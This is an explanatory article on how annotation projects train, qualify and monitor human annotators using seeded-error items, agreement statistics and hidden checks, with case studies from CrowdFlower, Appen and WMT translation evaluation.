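# Training and qualifying human annotators with seeded errors: pass marks, retraining and replacement

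## What seeded-error items and qualification tests are

A seeded-error item is a piece of work containing an error that somebody planted, or found and marked, in advance. Companies and researchers who pay people to judge AI output use these items to train them and to decide who may do the job. "Annotator" here means anyone the literature calls a worker, rater, labeler or marker, whether they attach labels, give scores or mark errors.

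Suppose a language model accurately summarizes a news article about a bridge that opened in 2014. A designer then changes 2014 to 2017 in the summary and leaves the rest alone. The designer now knows that this summary has an error and that the error is the date, while nobody yet knows whether the thousands of other summaries waiting to be judged have errors, or where. The item's gold answer, the response that the designers treat as correct, is to mark the date as wrong.

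The altered summary has three uses. As a training item, it goes to an annotator who gives a verdict and then learns the gold answer; if she let the date through, the trainer can show her the two years side by side. Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020), in *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, a guide from the financial data company Bloomberg, think this can be ideal for tasks with strict rules, because the answers are ready and feedback is quick. The price is the time that project managers spend preparing enough varied items. In a qualification test, the annotator meets the summary before any real work, and her score decides whether she gets any. As a hidden check, it turns up unannounced among ordinary summaries after she has started. (A designer would not use it all three ways on the same person, who would remember the bridge.)

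Ordinary summaries have no answer key. If an annotator approves 95 of 100, those 95 may be sound, or she may have approved most of them without reading them. The project can't check her work against the true number of errors because it hired her to find that number. The problem is worse for long texts. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, a study of how language researchers use people to evaluate long AI-written text, point out that such tasks lack reference answers. Some projects have an expert redo a sample of each annotator's work, but they must pay for this again with every new annotator. With a seeded item, the designers pay for the expertise once and can then score any annotator.

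### Hits and false alarms

An annotator's hit rate is the share of planted errors they catch. Their false alarm rate is the share of sound items they mark as wrong. Measuring only the hit rate is a serious mistake, as a hypothetical example shows. Three annotators take two tests of 20 summaries each. Every summary in the first test has a planted error, while the second test mixes ten faulty summaries with ten sound ones.

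| Annotator | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Score, 20 faulty | Score, 10 faulty and 10 sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Marks everything wrong | 100% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

On the all-faulty test, an annotator who marks everything wrong without reading it scores higher than a careful one. Including sound items removes that advantage, but a single overall score is still unreliable because it depends on the mix of sound and faulty items. If 18 of the 20 summaries were sound, an annotator could score 90 per cent by approving everything, and a test built to resemble the output of a good AI system would have a similar mix. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this problem.

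*CounterCount* (2026) used a mixed test recently. Its images are for checking whether AI models count what is in a picture or report the number they expect. In the altered images, a parrot may have four legs or a car six wheels. Before people could take part in the human comparison, they had to answer multiple-choice questions on ten images, four ordinary and six altered. A candidate who answered from general knowledge alone would get only the four ordinary images right.

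### Agreement is not correctness

Many projects have no gold answers and compare annotators with each other instead. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two people give the same response, but two people who respond at random will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching responses and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

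For example, two annotators might judge the same 100 summaries. Both call 80 of them sound and 10 faulty. They disagree on the other 10, with each annotator calling five of them faulty. The observed agreement, $p_o$, is therefore 0.90. Each annotator used "faulty" 15 times and "sound" 85 times. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would both have said "faulty" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of the items and both "sound" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, well below the observed agreement of 0.90.

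Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison between two results. When Mei and colleagues trained helpers to code papers, the helpers matched the lead authors on 81 per cent of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a person and a language model sorted 50 damaged answers into three kinds of failure. They matched on 78 per cent, but kappa was higher, at 0.63. Calculated from the published numbers, the agreement expected by chance was about 61 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second.

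A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with missing responses and more than two annotators. When one response is very rare, alpha can be low even though annotators usually agree. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, had pairs of readers record whether papers stated their annotators' country of origin. The readers agreed 88.7 per cent of the time, but alpha was −0.05. Hardly any papers gave the information, so a few scattered disagreements were enough to make alpha negative.

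None of these agreement measures shows whether the annotators are right. Suppose neither of the two annotators ever compares dates, so both approve the bridge summary and every other summary with a wrong year in it. They agree perfectly on those items, with a hit rate of zero. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) explain in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* that agreement shows the process is reliable, which good labels require, but that reliable annotators can still be wrong. Low agreement doesn't prove bad work either, since some questions have no single correct answer. Klie and colleagues also warn against the popular verbal scales, on which 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial", for example, because the boundaries are arbitrary.

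Known-answer items and agreement can therefore identify different people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a project on hate speech in German TikTok comments, one candidate got two of three attention checks right, below the 80 per cent threshold, and had to leave. Another passed the checks but was also excluded, for an average kappa of only 0.13 with the other annotators on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. An attention check is a weaker test than a seeded error because the annotator only has to follow an instruction to choose a particular response. It can catch someone who is not reading, but someone who reads every word and judges badly will pass.

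### Wrong admissions, wrong refusals and the choices behind them

A qualification test produces a false acceptance when it admits an annotator who is not good enough, and a false rejection when it turns away one who is. Counting these errors requires another way of knowing who should have passed, which projects rarely have. *AltRA-Test* (2026) contains an exception, though its annotators are language models and the test is meant to decide whether a model labels well enough to stand in for people. The researchers used a set of small photographs with established labels, so they could compare the test's results with each model's actual accuracy. They took the average human accuracy of 94 per cent as the standard. Of 45 combinations of model and prompt, nine met the standard and 36 did not. The test passed eight of the nine and none of the 36, which makes one false rejection and no false acceptances.

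Raising the pass mark, the minimum score an annotator needs to qualify, keeps out more bad annotators but also rejects more good ones. *CounterCount* sets its pass mark at 87.5 per cent over at least eight questions, which allows one mistake in eight. It estimates that requiring a perfect score would have wrongly rejected about a fifth of otherwise excellent annotators. How well a short test can separate good annotators from bad ones depends as much on the number of questions as on the pass mark.

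Four choices shape such a test, including the pass mark and how to make the items. The designer can plant an error, for example by changing 2014 to 2017. This takes little effort, and the designer knows exactly where the error is, but a planted error may be easier to spot than the ones AI systems actually make. Collecting genuine errors avoids that problem, but somebody skilled has to find them first.

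The person who writes the gold answers can also be wrong. The bridge summary may contain a second error, such as a misspelled name, that the language model introduced and the designer missed. An annotator who correctly marks that error will lose points for it.

Projects differ in how they treat annotators who fail. *MENLO* (2025), which studied whether AI responses read as if a native speaker had written them, used gold answers written by the researchers, set the pass mark at 80 per cent and retrained expert annotators who fell below it. The tests used English examples although the project covered 47 languages, so they presumably measured understanding of the guidelines more than a feel for the language being annotated. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected a large set of people's preferences among AI responses, removed any annotator who failed two or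 more attention tests during training.

### How common the practice is

Judging by published papers, most annotation projects don't use qualification tests, annotator training or items with known answers. Klie and colleagues read 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. Among those with manual annotation, 18 per cent mentioned a qualification test, 18 per cent mentioned training annotators, and only 9 per cent mentioned control questions, the survey's term for items with known answers mixed into the work. More of them, 26 per cent, used the cheaper method of filtering workers by track record, such as the share of their past tasks that clients had accepted. Just over half reported no annotator management of any kind.

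These percentages could be too high or too low. The sample leans toward popular datasets from leading venues, and Klie and colleagues suspect that this makes the field look better than it is. But they also suspect that papers often left out training that took place, especially with contractors.

In a newer survey, Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reports of annotator training rose from 12.9 per cent of tasks in 2018–2021 to 21.0 per cent in 2022–2025, on a generous definition that includes trial runs and earlier practice with the software. Screening of crowdworkers, people recruited through online platforms for small paid tasks, rose from about half to about seven in ten crowdsourced tasks. It fell from 24.3 to 17.9 per cent of all tasks because a smaller share of tasks was crowdsourced.

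Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers that use annotators to evaluate a model report less about training and quality control than papers that use them to build a dataset, and that this difference persisted throughout the period. Mei and colleagues hand-coded 284 papers on long AI-written text and found that 22 per cent described a procedure for ensuring annotation quality, and 6 per cent described filtering the results, for example with attention checks. Reporting is also sparse in hate speech research, where labels are often used for automatic moderation. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, lists 12 that tested annotators and 13 that trained them at the start. Another 69, about half the total, gave no clear account of quality assurance.

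For projects that use hidden checks, Tseng and colleagues recommend that the checks make up at least 5 per cent of the work items. The share should be higher for inexperienced annotators, who learn from the checks, and for work in which most items need no annotation, because inattentive annotators are then hard to tell from diligent ones. The checks should look exactly like ordinary items, and managers should keep adding new ones. At 5 per cent, an annotator who works through 200 summaries sees ten checks, so each mistake lowers her score by ten percentage points. The TikTok project used about ten attention checks per 100 items in its qualification test, five in the pilot and three in the main round. The 5 per cent figure is a rule of thumb from a 2019 workshop, where more than 30 of Bloomberg's annotation managers pooled their practices and then rated how much each one mattered.

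## Planted errors in business listings at CrowdFlower, 2010 to 2011

Business listings suit planted errors because a stated address is either right or wrong. CrowdFlower, founded in San Francisco in 2007, split jobs such as checking these listings into small tasks and offered them to paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks, and other channels. Each new job needed its own gold items, and writing them by hand was slow. *Programmatic Gold*, a 2011 paper by Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues, described a way to automate most of that work.

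### From a worker's mistake to a test item

Staff first audit workers' past answers and sort the mistakes by type. One common mistake was accepting the details of a business with the right name but in the wrong city. For each type, someone writes a rule, called a mutation, that puts the same kind of error into a correct record. A program then applies the rule to as many correct records as the job needs and attaches a message explaining the error.

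One of the paper's examples is Gramercy Tavern, a restaurant in New York. The program takes the correct listing and moves the address to another city but keeps the name. The gold answer for the altered listing is "wrong", and a worker who accepts it sees a message pointing out the city. The original listing can also serve as a test item, with "correct" as the gold answer. Once the rule is written, the program can make 500 faulty listings from 500 correct ones with almost no extra labor.

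Because the rule copies a mistake that workers made, the planted error should be closer to a real one than an error a designer invented. But the rule copies the type of mistake, not necessarily its difficulty. A wrong address for a New York restaurant is easier to catch if it is in Chicago than if it belongs to a sister restaurant ten blocks away. Auditors also can't write rules for mistakes they haven't noticed.

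Automatically generated errors can be much cruder when they don't start from workers' mistakes. In *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), a program proposed general statements based on data from the web, and crowd workers judged whether they were true. The researchers made some false test statements by adding "not" to statements that followed logically from their definitions, which produced sentences such as "Not every software is software". A worker could get all of these right by rejecting any sentence that began with "Not every". Other false statements came from the program's own output.

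### Training, warnings and appeals

A new worker on a CrowdFlower job had to answer four gold items correctly before starting real work. Workers who answered an item wrong saw the explanation for it. After training, gold items appeared unannounced among the real ones. CrowdFlower calculated a worker's accuracy only after four of these hidden checks, so one early mistake couldn't end anyone's work. After that, workers got a warning if their accuracy fell below one threshold, and had to leave the job if it fell below a second, lower threshold of 70 per cent.

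Four checks are very few for deciding whether to remove a worker. With a pass mark of 70 per cent, a worker is allowed one mistake after four, five or six checks, and two after seven. If the company rescored workers after every check and counted nothing else, a good worker, who is right 90 per cent of the time, would have an 11 per cent chance of being removed by the sixth check, and someone guessing at yes-or-no questions would have an 11 per cent chance of remaining. The explanations and the warning should help the good worker more than the guesser, who isn't reading them.

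Workers could also contest a gold answer they thought was wrong. Automation makes this more important, since one bad rule or source record can produce a batch of bad items. For example, if a restaurant moves after somebody has confirmed its listing, a worker who approves everything will score better on that item than one who checks the address. If many workers contest the same item, staff have a reason to recheck it.

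### What the two experiments found

Oleson and colleagues first compared three versions of a task, one without gold items, one with hand-made gold and one with automatic gold. Results were 88 per cent accurate without gold and 99 per cent accurate with either kind.

The audits behind the paper's accuracy figures covered only about 100 to 250 items. If 88 of 100 audited items are correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 80 to 93 per cent. If 99 are correct, the range is roughly 95 to nearly 100. The gain from using gold is too large to attribute to sampling, but audits of this size could easily miss a difference of two or three points between hand-made and automatic gold. The 11-point gain also combines the effects of teaching honest workers, removing careless ones and any deterrence of people who came to cheat, and the comparison can't separate them.

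The second experiment was much larger, with 22,000 business listings. CrowdFlower ran it in four iterations, over which the number of hand-made gold items fell from 511 to 10. If each item takes five minutes to write, which is only a guess, the writing time would fall from about 43 hours to less than one, although staff would still have to audit mistakes and write the mutation rules. Working in rounds suits the method because staff can use mistakes from one round to write rules for the next. But it also makes the results harder to interpret, since workers in later rounds may simply have had more practice.

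The paper's baseline figures differ between its text and its table, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The figures also come from the company selling the service. The reduction in hand-made items is more reliable because it is a count and doesn't depend on a small audit.

### Choosing the mix of test items

A program can generate any number of items of each type, so the designer has to choose the mix. CrowdFlower had evidence against copying the frequencies in the real work. It came from an earlier experiment reported in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010), three of whose four authors worked at the company.

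Workers judged search results from a large online retailer and labeled each one "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" or "Spam". An iPhone case, for instance, is "Not Matching" for the search "iphone". In the test set, 82.67 per cent of the results were "Not Matching", so a worker could reach that accuracy by giving that answer every time.

Le and colleagues ran five versions of the task at once and randomly assigned 255 workers to them. The versions had the same instructions, pay and layout, and differed only in the mix of correct answers in the training items. Workers had to complete 20 training results successfully before they could start. After that, they saw five more gold items for every 20 results and got an explanation whenever they answered one wrong. Of the 149 people who did the training, 116 passed.

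The table gives the average performance of individual workers. Precision is the share of the results they marked "Not Matching" that were truly "Not Matching", and recall is the share of all truly "Not Matching" results that they marked correctly.

| "Not Matching" share of training items | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 90.9% | 70.4% |
| 23.3% | 70.8% | 89.5% | 71.4% |
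| 47.3% | 74.9% | 93.0% | 77.4% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 91.7% | 80.0% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 91.5% | 82.8% |

Individual workers were most accurate after training with the 84 per cent mix, which was close to the natural one. The retailer, however, would use the majority vote of five workers on each result. Those votes were 87.67 per cent accurate after training with the 47.3 per cent mix, in which "Matching" and "Not Matching" were almost equally common, but only 85 per cent accurate after training with the natural mix.

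Le and colleagues attribute this to what workers learn from the training items. A worker who keeps seeing "Not Matching" as the right answer comes to expect it and misses the exceptions. That raises the worker's own score when most results are "Not Matching". It probably harms the majority vote, because workers with the same expectation miss the same exceptions, and voting can't correct a mistake that most workers make. Workers trained on the even mix made more mistakes individually, but their mistakes apparently overlapped less.

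The advantage is small. If the test set had 600 results, which fits the published percentages, the even group got 16 more right than the natural group. Only 25 workers passed the training in the even group and 17 in the natural one. The share of "Off Topic" training items also varied, so the groups differed in more than the balance between the two main answers.

Oleson and colleagues applied the same idea to types of error. Suppose that 80 per cent of the mistakes in a set of listings are wrong cities and 5 per cent are wrong phone numbers. A test of 20 faulty listings in those proportions would include one wrong phone number, so a worker who never checked phone numbers could score 95 per cent. With four types of error and five listings of each, the same worker would score 75 per cent and see five explanations about phone numbers instead of one. The worker would still pass if the pass mark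 were 70 per cent. This is a good argument for an even spread of error types, but the 2010 experiment didn't test it, because it varied only the correct answers.

### When workers learn the answers

Gold items stop working once workers recognize them. Oleson and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 97 to 85 per cent as workers learned which items were gold. A worker who knows which items are checked can answer those carefully and rush the rest, so her score stays high while her other work gets worse. Somebody has to audit ordinary items to detect the decline.

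Workers can also carry expectations from one job to the next. Le and colleagues had run similar tasks many times over the previous year, and about 80 per cent of the results were usually "Matching". Because returning workers might have learned this pattern, the researchers made "Not Matching" the most common answer in their experiment and used training items that had never appeared on a crowdsourcing platform.

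In large jobs, it is hard to avoid repeating hand-made gold items. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) report in *All That Glitters is Gold* that by 2018 CrowdFlower's default was a quiz of ten gold items followed by pages of ten items, one of them a hidden check, with three workers judging each ordinary item. With those settings, 22,000 listings would need about 7,300 hidden checks. If the company had only 511 gold items, each would appear about 14 times. No single worker would see an item twice, but workers talk to each other and could share the answers.

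Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, used the logs of two real jobs to simulate workers who shared information about the items they had seen. They found that the group could identify many of the gold items when the set was small and reused. The simulated workers stayed above the 70 per cent threshold while answering only part of the work carefully. This is close to a worst case, because every simulated worker shared information. If only one in ten did, they would save almost no time.

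Checco and colleagues also considered several remedies:

- **More gold items.** A larger set makes repetition rarer, but it is expensive. They estimate that raising the gold share in one of the jobs from 4.4 to 12.4 per cent would add 54 per cent to the cost of the crowd work.
- **Keeping workers longer.** If fewer people do more work each, the job uses fewer gold items on entry quizzes, and the same items come up less often across the group. Experienced workers may also do better work.
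- **Fresh items.** Generating a new gold item each time would be ideal, but the items have to differ enough from one another. Near-copies made from the same record can still give themselves away, so automatic gold needs careful design.
- **Showing the least-used items first.** This made no significant difference in the simulation.
- **Timing workers.** Unusually fast answers can reveal cheating, but a time limit also catches honest people who are quick.

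Designers can also check a smaller share of the work of people who label a lot. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that, when a project estimates a worker's quality from gold items alone, the number of checks should be the square root of the number of labels the worker provides. Someone who labels 100 items would get 10 checks, the same as under a one-in-ten rule, but someone who labels 2,500 would get 50 instead of 250. This would make a gold set last much longer, and it suits projects that keep the same workers.

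### Appen's test questions today

CrowdFlower renamed itself Figure Eight. The data company Appen (2019) announced in March 2019 that it would buy Figure Eight, and completed the purchase in April. Gold items, called "test questions", are still central to the platform.

Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, which covers its current tool, describes two modes. In "Quiz Only", people answer test questions and do no real work. In "Quiz + Work", they must pass the quiz before they start working, and they get more test questions as they work. The client sets the minimum accuracy, the quiz length and how often test questions appear. Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings* says the company's older tool removes anyone who falls below the minimum at any time and disregards all their answers. Appen's *Quality Management* lesson adds that the tool then gets replacement answers from someone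 who has stayed above the minimum.

The quiz screens out more guessers than CrowdFlower's original four items, but some still pass. On ten yes-or-no questions with a pass mark of 70 per cent, a person who guesses has a 17 per cent chance of passing. Raising the mark to 80 per cent reduces that to about 5 per cent, but it also raises the chance of rejecting someone who is right 90 per cent of the time from about 1 per cent to 7 per cent.

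Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 test questions for a job and lets each worker see a question only once, which limits how much one worker can do. With 50 questions, a ten-question quiz and one test question on each page of ten rows, a worker runs out after 40 pages, or 360 ordinary rows. With 100 questions, the limit is 810 rows. In the current tool, clients can let workers continue past the limit, but those workers, who are among the most productive on the job, are then no longer checked.

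Much of Appen's other advice follows from the problems CrowdFlower met. Appen tells clients to make test questions look exactly like ordinary rows, to use equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and to write a full explanation for each question, including why the wrong answers are wrong. Clients who are worried about sharing can hide the answers so that people don't learn which rows were test questions, but then people can't learn from their mistakes either. A client who wants both teaching and secrecy needs separate sets of test questions for the quiz and the work, which the current tool allows.

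Appen now shows clients how many people missed each question and how many contested it, with their reasons. If the client corrects the gold answer or disables the question, the platform recalculates the affected scores, and people who failed because of that question can return to work. The platform pauses the job when too many people miss or contest the questions.

Appen's *How to: Monitoring Test Questions* gives two examples of why gold answers need review. In one, the gold answer for the sentiment of a tweet was "Neutral", but every contributor correctly chose "Negative". In the other, the gold answer for a tweet's number of likes had gone out of date, and every contributor gave the new number. Without a review, the platform would have marked down everybody who did the work properly. Unanimous disagreement is easy to notice, but if only the most careful tenth of workers can see that a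 gold answer is wrong, few people will complain and those workers will lose points.

Appen's current tool makes test questions only from rows already in the client's dataset, so a client who wants a listing with the wrong city has to alter the record before uploading it with the other data. The quiz, the hidden checks and the appeals have become standard features, but clients who want automatic mutations like those of 2011 have to build them themselves.

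Oleson and colleagues limited the method to tasks with definite answers. A wrong city is wrong for every worker, but a mutation rule can't guarantee a wrong answer where reasonable people differ. Even in translation, where researchers also plant errors, one sentence can have many acceptable versions. Where disagreement is mild, Appen accepts several answers, such as both "Slightly Positive" and "Highly Positive" for the same tweet. For people who choose the better of two language model responses, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) selects as gold only comparisons whose answer is highly certain. These items can catch someone who isn't trying, but they are less useful for finding out who judges close comparisons well, because they don't include any.

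## Damaged translations as a test of translation raters, 2013 to 2026

A sentence has many acceptable translations, and experts often disagree about how good a particular one is. WMT is an annual machine translation workshop, now a conference, where research groups compare their systems. In 2014, all its annotators were experts, but their judgments would have made a poor answer key for testing raters. They agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.37, and with themselves at 0.52 when they judged the same translations twice.

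Yvette Graham and three colleagues at the University of Melbourne found a way to test annotators without knowing what score a translation deserves. They damage a machine translation by deleting or repeating words, and the same annotator scores both versions at different points in the task. A generous annotator may give the original 90 and a strict one 50, but each should score the damaged version lower.

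*Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) used damaged translations to test raters judging fluency, meaning how natural a translation reads. *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2017) added adequacy, meaning how much of the original meaning survives.

### How the tasks worked

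Workers on Mechanical Turk rated one translation at a time by moving an unnumbered slider, which recorded a score from 0 to 100. They couldn't go back and change a score. When they rated adequacy, the screen also showed a human translation of the same sentence, so they only had to know the target language. Each task in the 2017 study had 100 items.

| Type of item | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translations | 70 | The real work; 30 of them also belong to a pair |
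| Human reference translations | 10 | Each pairs with a machine translation of the same sentence |
| Damaged translations | 10 | Each pairs with its undamaged original |
| Repeats | 10 | Each is an exact copy of an earlier or later item |

At least 40 other items separated the two members of a pair, so a worker was unlikely to remember the first score. For the adequacy test, a program damaged each translation by deleting a run of words. In early trials, longer translations had to lose more words before the damage had a reliable effect.

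| Words in the translation | Words deleted |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–8 | 3 |
| 9–15 | 4 |
| 16–20 | 5 |
| More than 20 | One-fifth of the total, rounded down |

For example, "The minister opened the new bridge on Friday morning" has nine words, so it loses four, or 44 per cent, and might become "The minister opened Friday morning". A 20-word translation loses five, or 25 per cent. Oddly, a translation of 21 to 24 words loses only four.

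Deleting words can leave a sentence fluent, so for the fluency test the program instead picked two words at random and copied them elsewhere in the sentence, away from the originals and from both ends.

The method assumes that damaging a translation makes it worse, which won't always be true. The deleted words may have been padding, or the original may have been so bad that both versions score close to zero. A few such pairs have little effect because each worker is judged on all of their pairs.

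### A statistical test as the pass mark

Workers scoring with a slider rarely give the same translation exactly the same score twice. An eight-point drop on a damaged translation therefore means little if the worker's scores for identical translations also differ by eight points. Graham and colleagues measured this noise with the repeated items. A worker passed if her score drops on damaged pairs were significantly larger than the differences between her scores on repeated pairs (Wilcoxon rank-sum test, p < 0.05).

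The test ranks all the differences together and estimates how often the damaged pairs would rank this high by chance alone. Here is an invented example with two workers and only five pairs of each kind.

| Invented worker | Drops on damaged pairs | Differences on repeated pairs | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7, 14, 19, 26, 33 | 2, 3, 5, 8, 11 | 0.016 |
| Ben | −12, 6, 11, 18, 35 | 4, 9, 15, 22, 30 | 0.65 |

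Ranked from smallest to largest, Ana's five drops are 4th, 7th, 8th, 9th and 10th, and these ranks add up to 38. There are 252 ways to pick five ranks out of ten, and only four of them add up to 38 or more. If the damage made no difference to her scores, a total this high would come up 1.6 per cent of the time, so Ana passes. Ben's drops are 1st, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 10th, which add up to 26, and a total at least that high would come up by chance 65 per cent of the time. He scored the damaged versions 11.6 points lower on average, but his scores for identical translations differed by even more, so he fails.

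With a pass threshold of 0.05, someone who clicks at random will pass about one time in 20. A mediocre worker also becomes more likely to pass as she completes more tasks, even if her judgment doesn't improve. Suppose that her score drop on a damaged pair exceeds her score difference on a repeated pair 65 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. By a rough calculation, she would have a 27 per cent chance of passing after one task and an 84 per cent chance after five.

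The choice of statistical test matters as much as the threshold. In the 2013 study, Graham and colleagues applied two tests to the same workers at the same threshold. Only 13.1 per cent of the workers passed under Welch's t-test, which compares averages, while 35.7 per cent passed under the Mann-Whitney test, also called the rank-sum test. The later study used the more lenient Mann-Whitney test.

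The method also depends on workers rating with a slider. When they used a five-point scale instead, filtering them with Welch's t-test barely improved their agreement with themselves and lowered their agreement with each other by 6.2 percentage points. Five categories are probably too coarse to show the small differences the test relies on.

### Who passed and who got paid

The 2017 study repeated WMT's 2012 evaluation of Spanish-English translation in both directions. Pass rates varied widely.

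| Evaluation | Tasks submitted | Tasks paid for | Tasks by workers who passed | Share of workers who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English, fluency | 288 | 260 (90%) | 152 (53%) | 52% |
| Spanish to English, adequacy | 543 | 410 (76%) | 192 (35%) | 30% |
| English to Spanish, fluency | 336 | 250 (74%) | 211 (63%) | 57% |
| English to Spanish, adequacy | 278 | 245 (88%) | 204 (73%) | 46% |

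In the last row, fewer than half the workers passed, but those who did had done almost three-quarters of the tasks. Better workers may have stayed longer, or staying longer may have made it easier to pass.

Graham and colleagues discarded all the work of anyone who failed but often paid for it anyway. They thought the test was too strict to decide someone's pay, since an honest worker might lack the reading skills or consistency to pass. They refused payment only when they were almost certain the worker was cheating. A typical sign was nearly the same average score for human translations, machine translations and damaged ones. The adequacy task included another check, in which a human translation sometimes appeared below an identical copy of itself. Anyone who read both would see that they matched, yet many workers gave these items low scores.

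Of the 1,165 tasks the researchers paid for, 406 came from workers who had failed. At 50 cents for a fluency task and 90 cents for an adequacy task, the unusable work cost about $307 before Amazon's fees. The amount is small because the pay was very low, between $1.10 and $1.50 an hour at the average speed of the workers who passed. Graham and colleagues say that offering $1 or more per task in a pilot attracted many more people whose work they had to pay for but couldn't use. Low pay may also have put off careful people, so these pass rates are a poor guide to how better-paid annotators would do.

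The judgments that passed the filter ranked the translation systems in much the same order as WMT had. With equal numbers of judgments, they showed a significant difference in 69.7 per cent of Spanish-to-English system pairs, compared with 19.7 per cent for WMT's method. The filter can't account for all of this gain, because WMT's annotators had ranked five translations at a time, while these workers scored them one at a time on a slider.

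### The case against a one-off qualification test

Graham and colleagues didn't use a qualification test because an anonymous worker can get somebody else to take it, and a skilled worker can take it carefully and then rush the paid work. Hidden checks throughout the work test whoever is actually doing it. They also make rushing harder because the worker doesn't know which items are checks.

Accuracy at CrowdFlower dropped once workers could recognize the gold items, which supports the second point because it suggests that some people take care only when they expect to be checked. But Graham and colleagues had no comparison group that took a qualification test, so they didn't measure how often either problem occurs.

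Their own method doesn't fully solve the second problem either. It combines all of a worker's pairs into one result, so someone who starts carefully and then gets careless can still pass because of her early work. Testing each task separately would detect the change, but with only ten damaged pairs per task, it would also fail many decent workers.

Hidden checks also identify bad workers only after they have done the work. A qualification test could have prevented some of the 406 wasted tasks, but it would probably have added more tasks than it saved. The four evaluations had 503 workers, counting each person once per evaluation they joined. Giving each a 100-item test, the length of one task, would have taken 503 tasks. In the largest evaluation, the average worker did fewer than two tasks, too few to justify a test that long. A test is easier to justify for annotators who stay for weeks.

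The worry about impostors also applies mainly to anonymous workers, and matters much less when a translation agency supplies people whose identity it knows. So the argument is a good reason not to rely on a qualification test alone, particularly on an anonymous platform, but it doesn't justify avoiding tests altogether. Appen's "Quiz + Work" mode combines a test with hidden checks.

### Random words and professional translators

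WMT adopted Graham's 0-to-100 scoring as its official method in 2017. As translations improved, researchers wanted annotators to point out the errors as well. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed having annotators mark each faulty stretch of text as a minor or major error and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. The paper compared this method with an older one, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which trained experts also classify each error by type and a formula turns the marks into a score.

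Both groups' work included hidden checks in which random words replaced part of a translation. In one example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Each annotator saw both the original and the damaged version within 100 segments.

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, used similar checks on annotators who corrected a language model's error marks. In the damaged segments, the model's marks left out the random words, so an annotator who accepted the marks unchanged would miss those words. The table shows how often annotators passed by three standards.

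| Standard for passing | Error span annotation | With AI suggestions | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the original a higher score | 86% | 76% | 78% |
| Marked fewer errors in the original | 54% | 61% | 70% |
| Marked the damaged words | 56% | 71% | 76% |

These annotators were professional translators or bilingual speakers, and the damage was absurd, so the failures are surprising. Some probably reflect the standard for passing more than the annotator. A person using error span annotation can notice the random words and take 30 points off the score without marking them as an error. If the random words replace a phrase that already had an error, the number of errors may not change. The first group would pass 86 per cent of its checks by one standard and 54 per cent by another, and the people running a project would have to choose between them before removing anybody.

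The checks can also disturb the work they are meant to monitor. Zouhar and colleagues found that annotators accepted 84 per cent of the AI's suggestions in the document just before a damaged one and 73 per cent in the one just after. Seeing the AI miss obvious nonsense apparently made them trust it less, even though its other suggestions were no worse than before.

### Control tasks at WMT25

WMT stopped using these checks in 2025. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, attribute this to the checks' cost and low reliability, citing Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan. That year, annotators began with an interactive tutorial. The organizers divided the work into tasks of about an hour, and everyone working on a language pair did the same "control task" in addition to their own tasks. Every segment received two annotations.

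The time saved depends on the number of annotators. For English to Japanese, WMT25 collected 7,182 annotations at an average of 89.2 seconds each, or about 178 hours. Adding control items in Graham's proportion, 30 for every 70 real translations, would have taken another 76 hours. Having 40 annotators each spend an hour on the same control task takes 40 hours, and having the two English to Ukrainian annotators do so takes two hours.

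A control task contains ordinary translations without gold answers, so it measures agreement between annotators. It can show that one annotator is stricter than the rest or that her scores follow a different pattern, but it can't show who is right. It also can't be used where one person does all the annotation, as happened for Czech to German and English to Czech.

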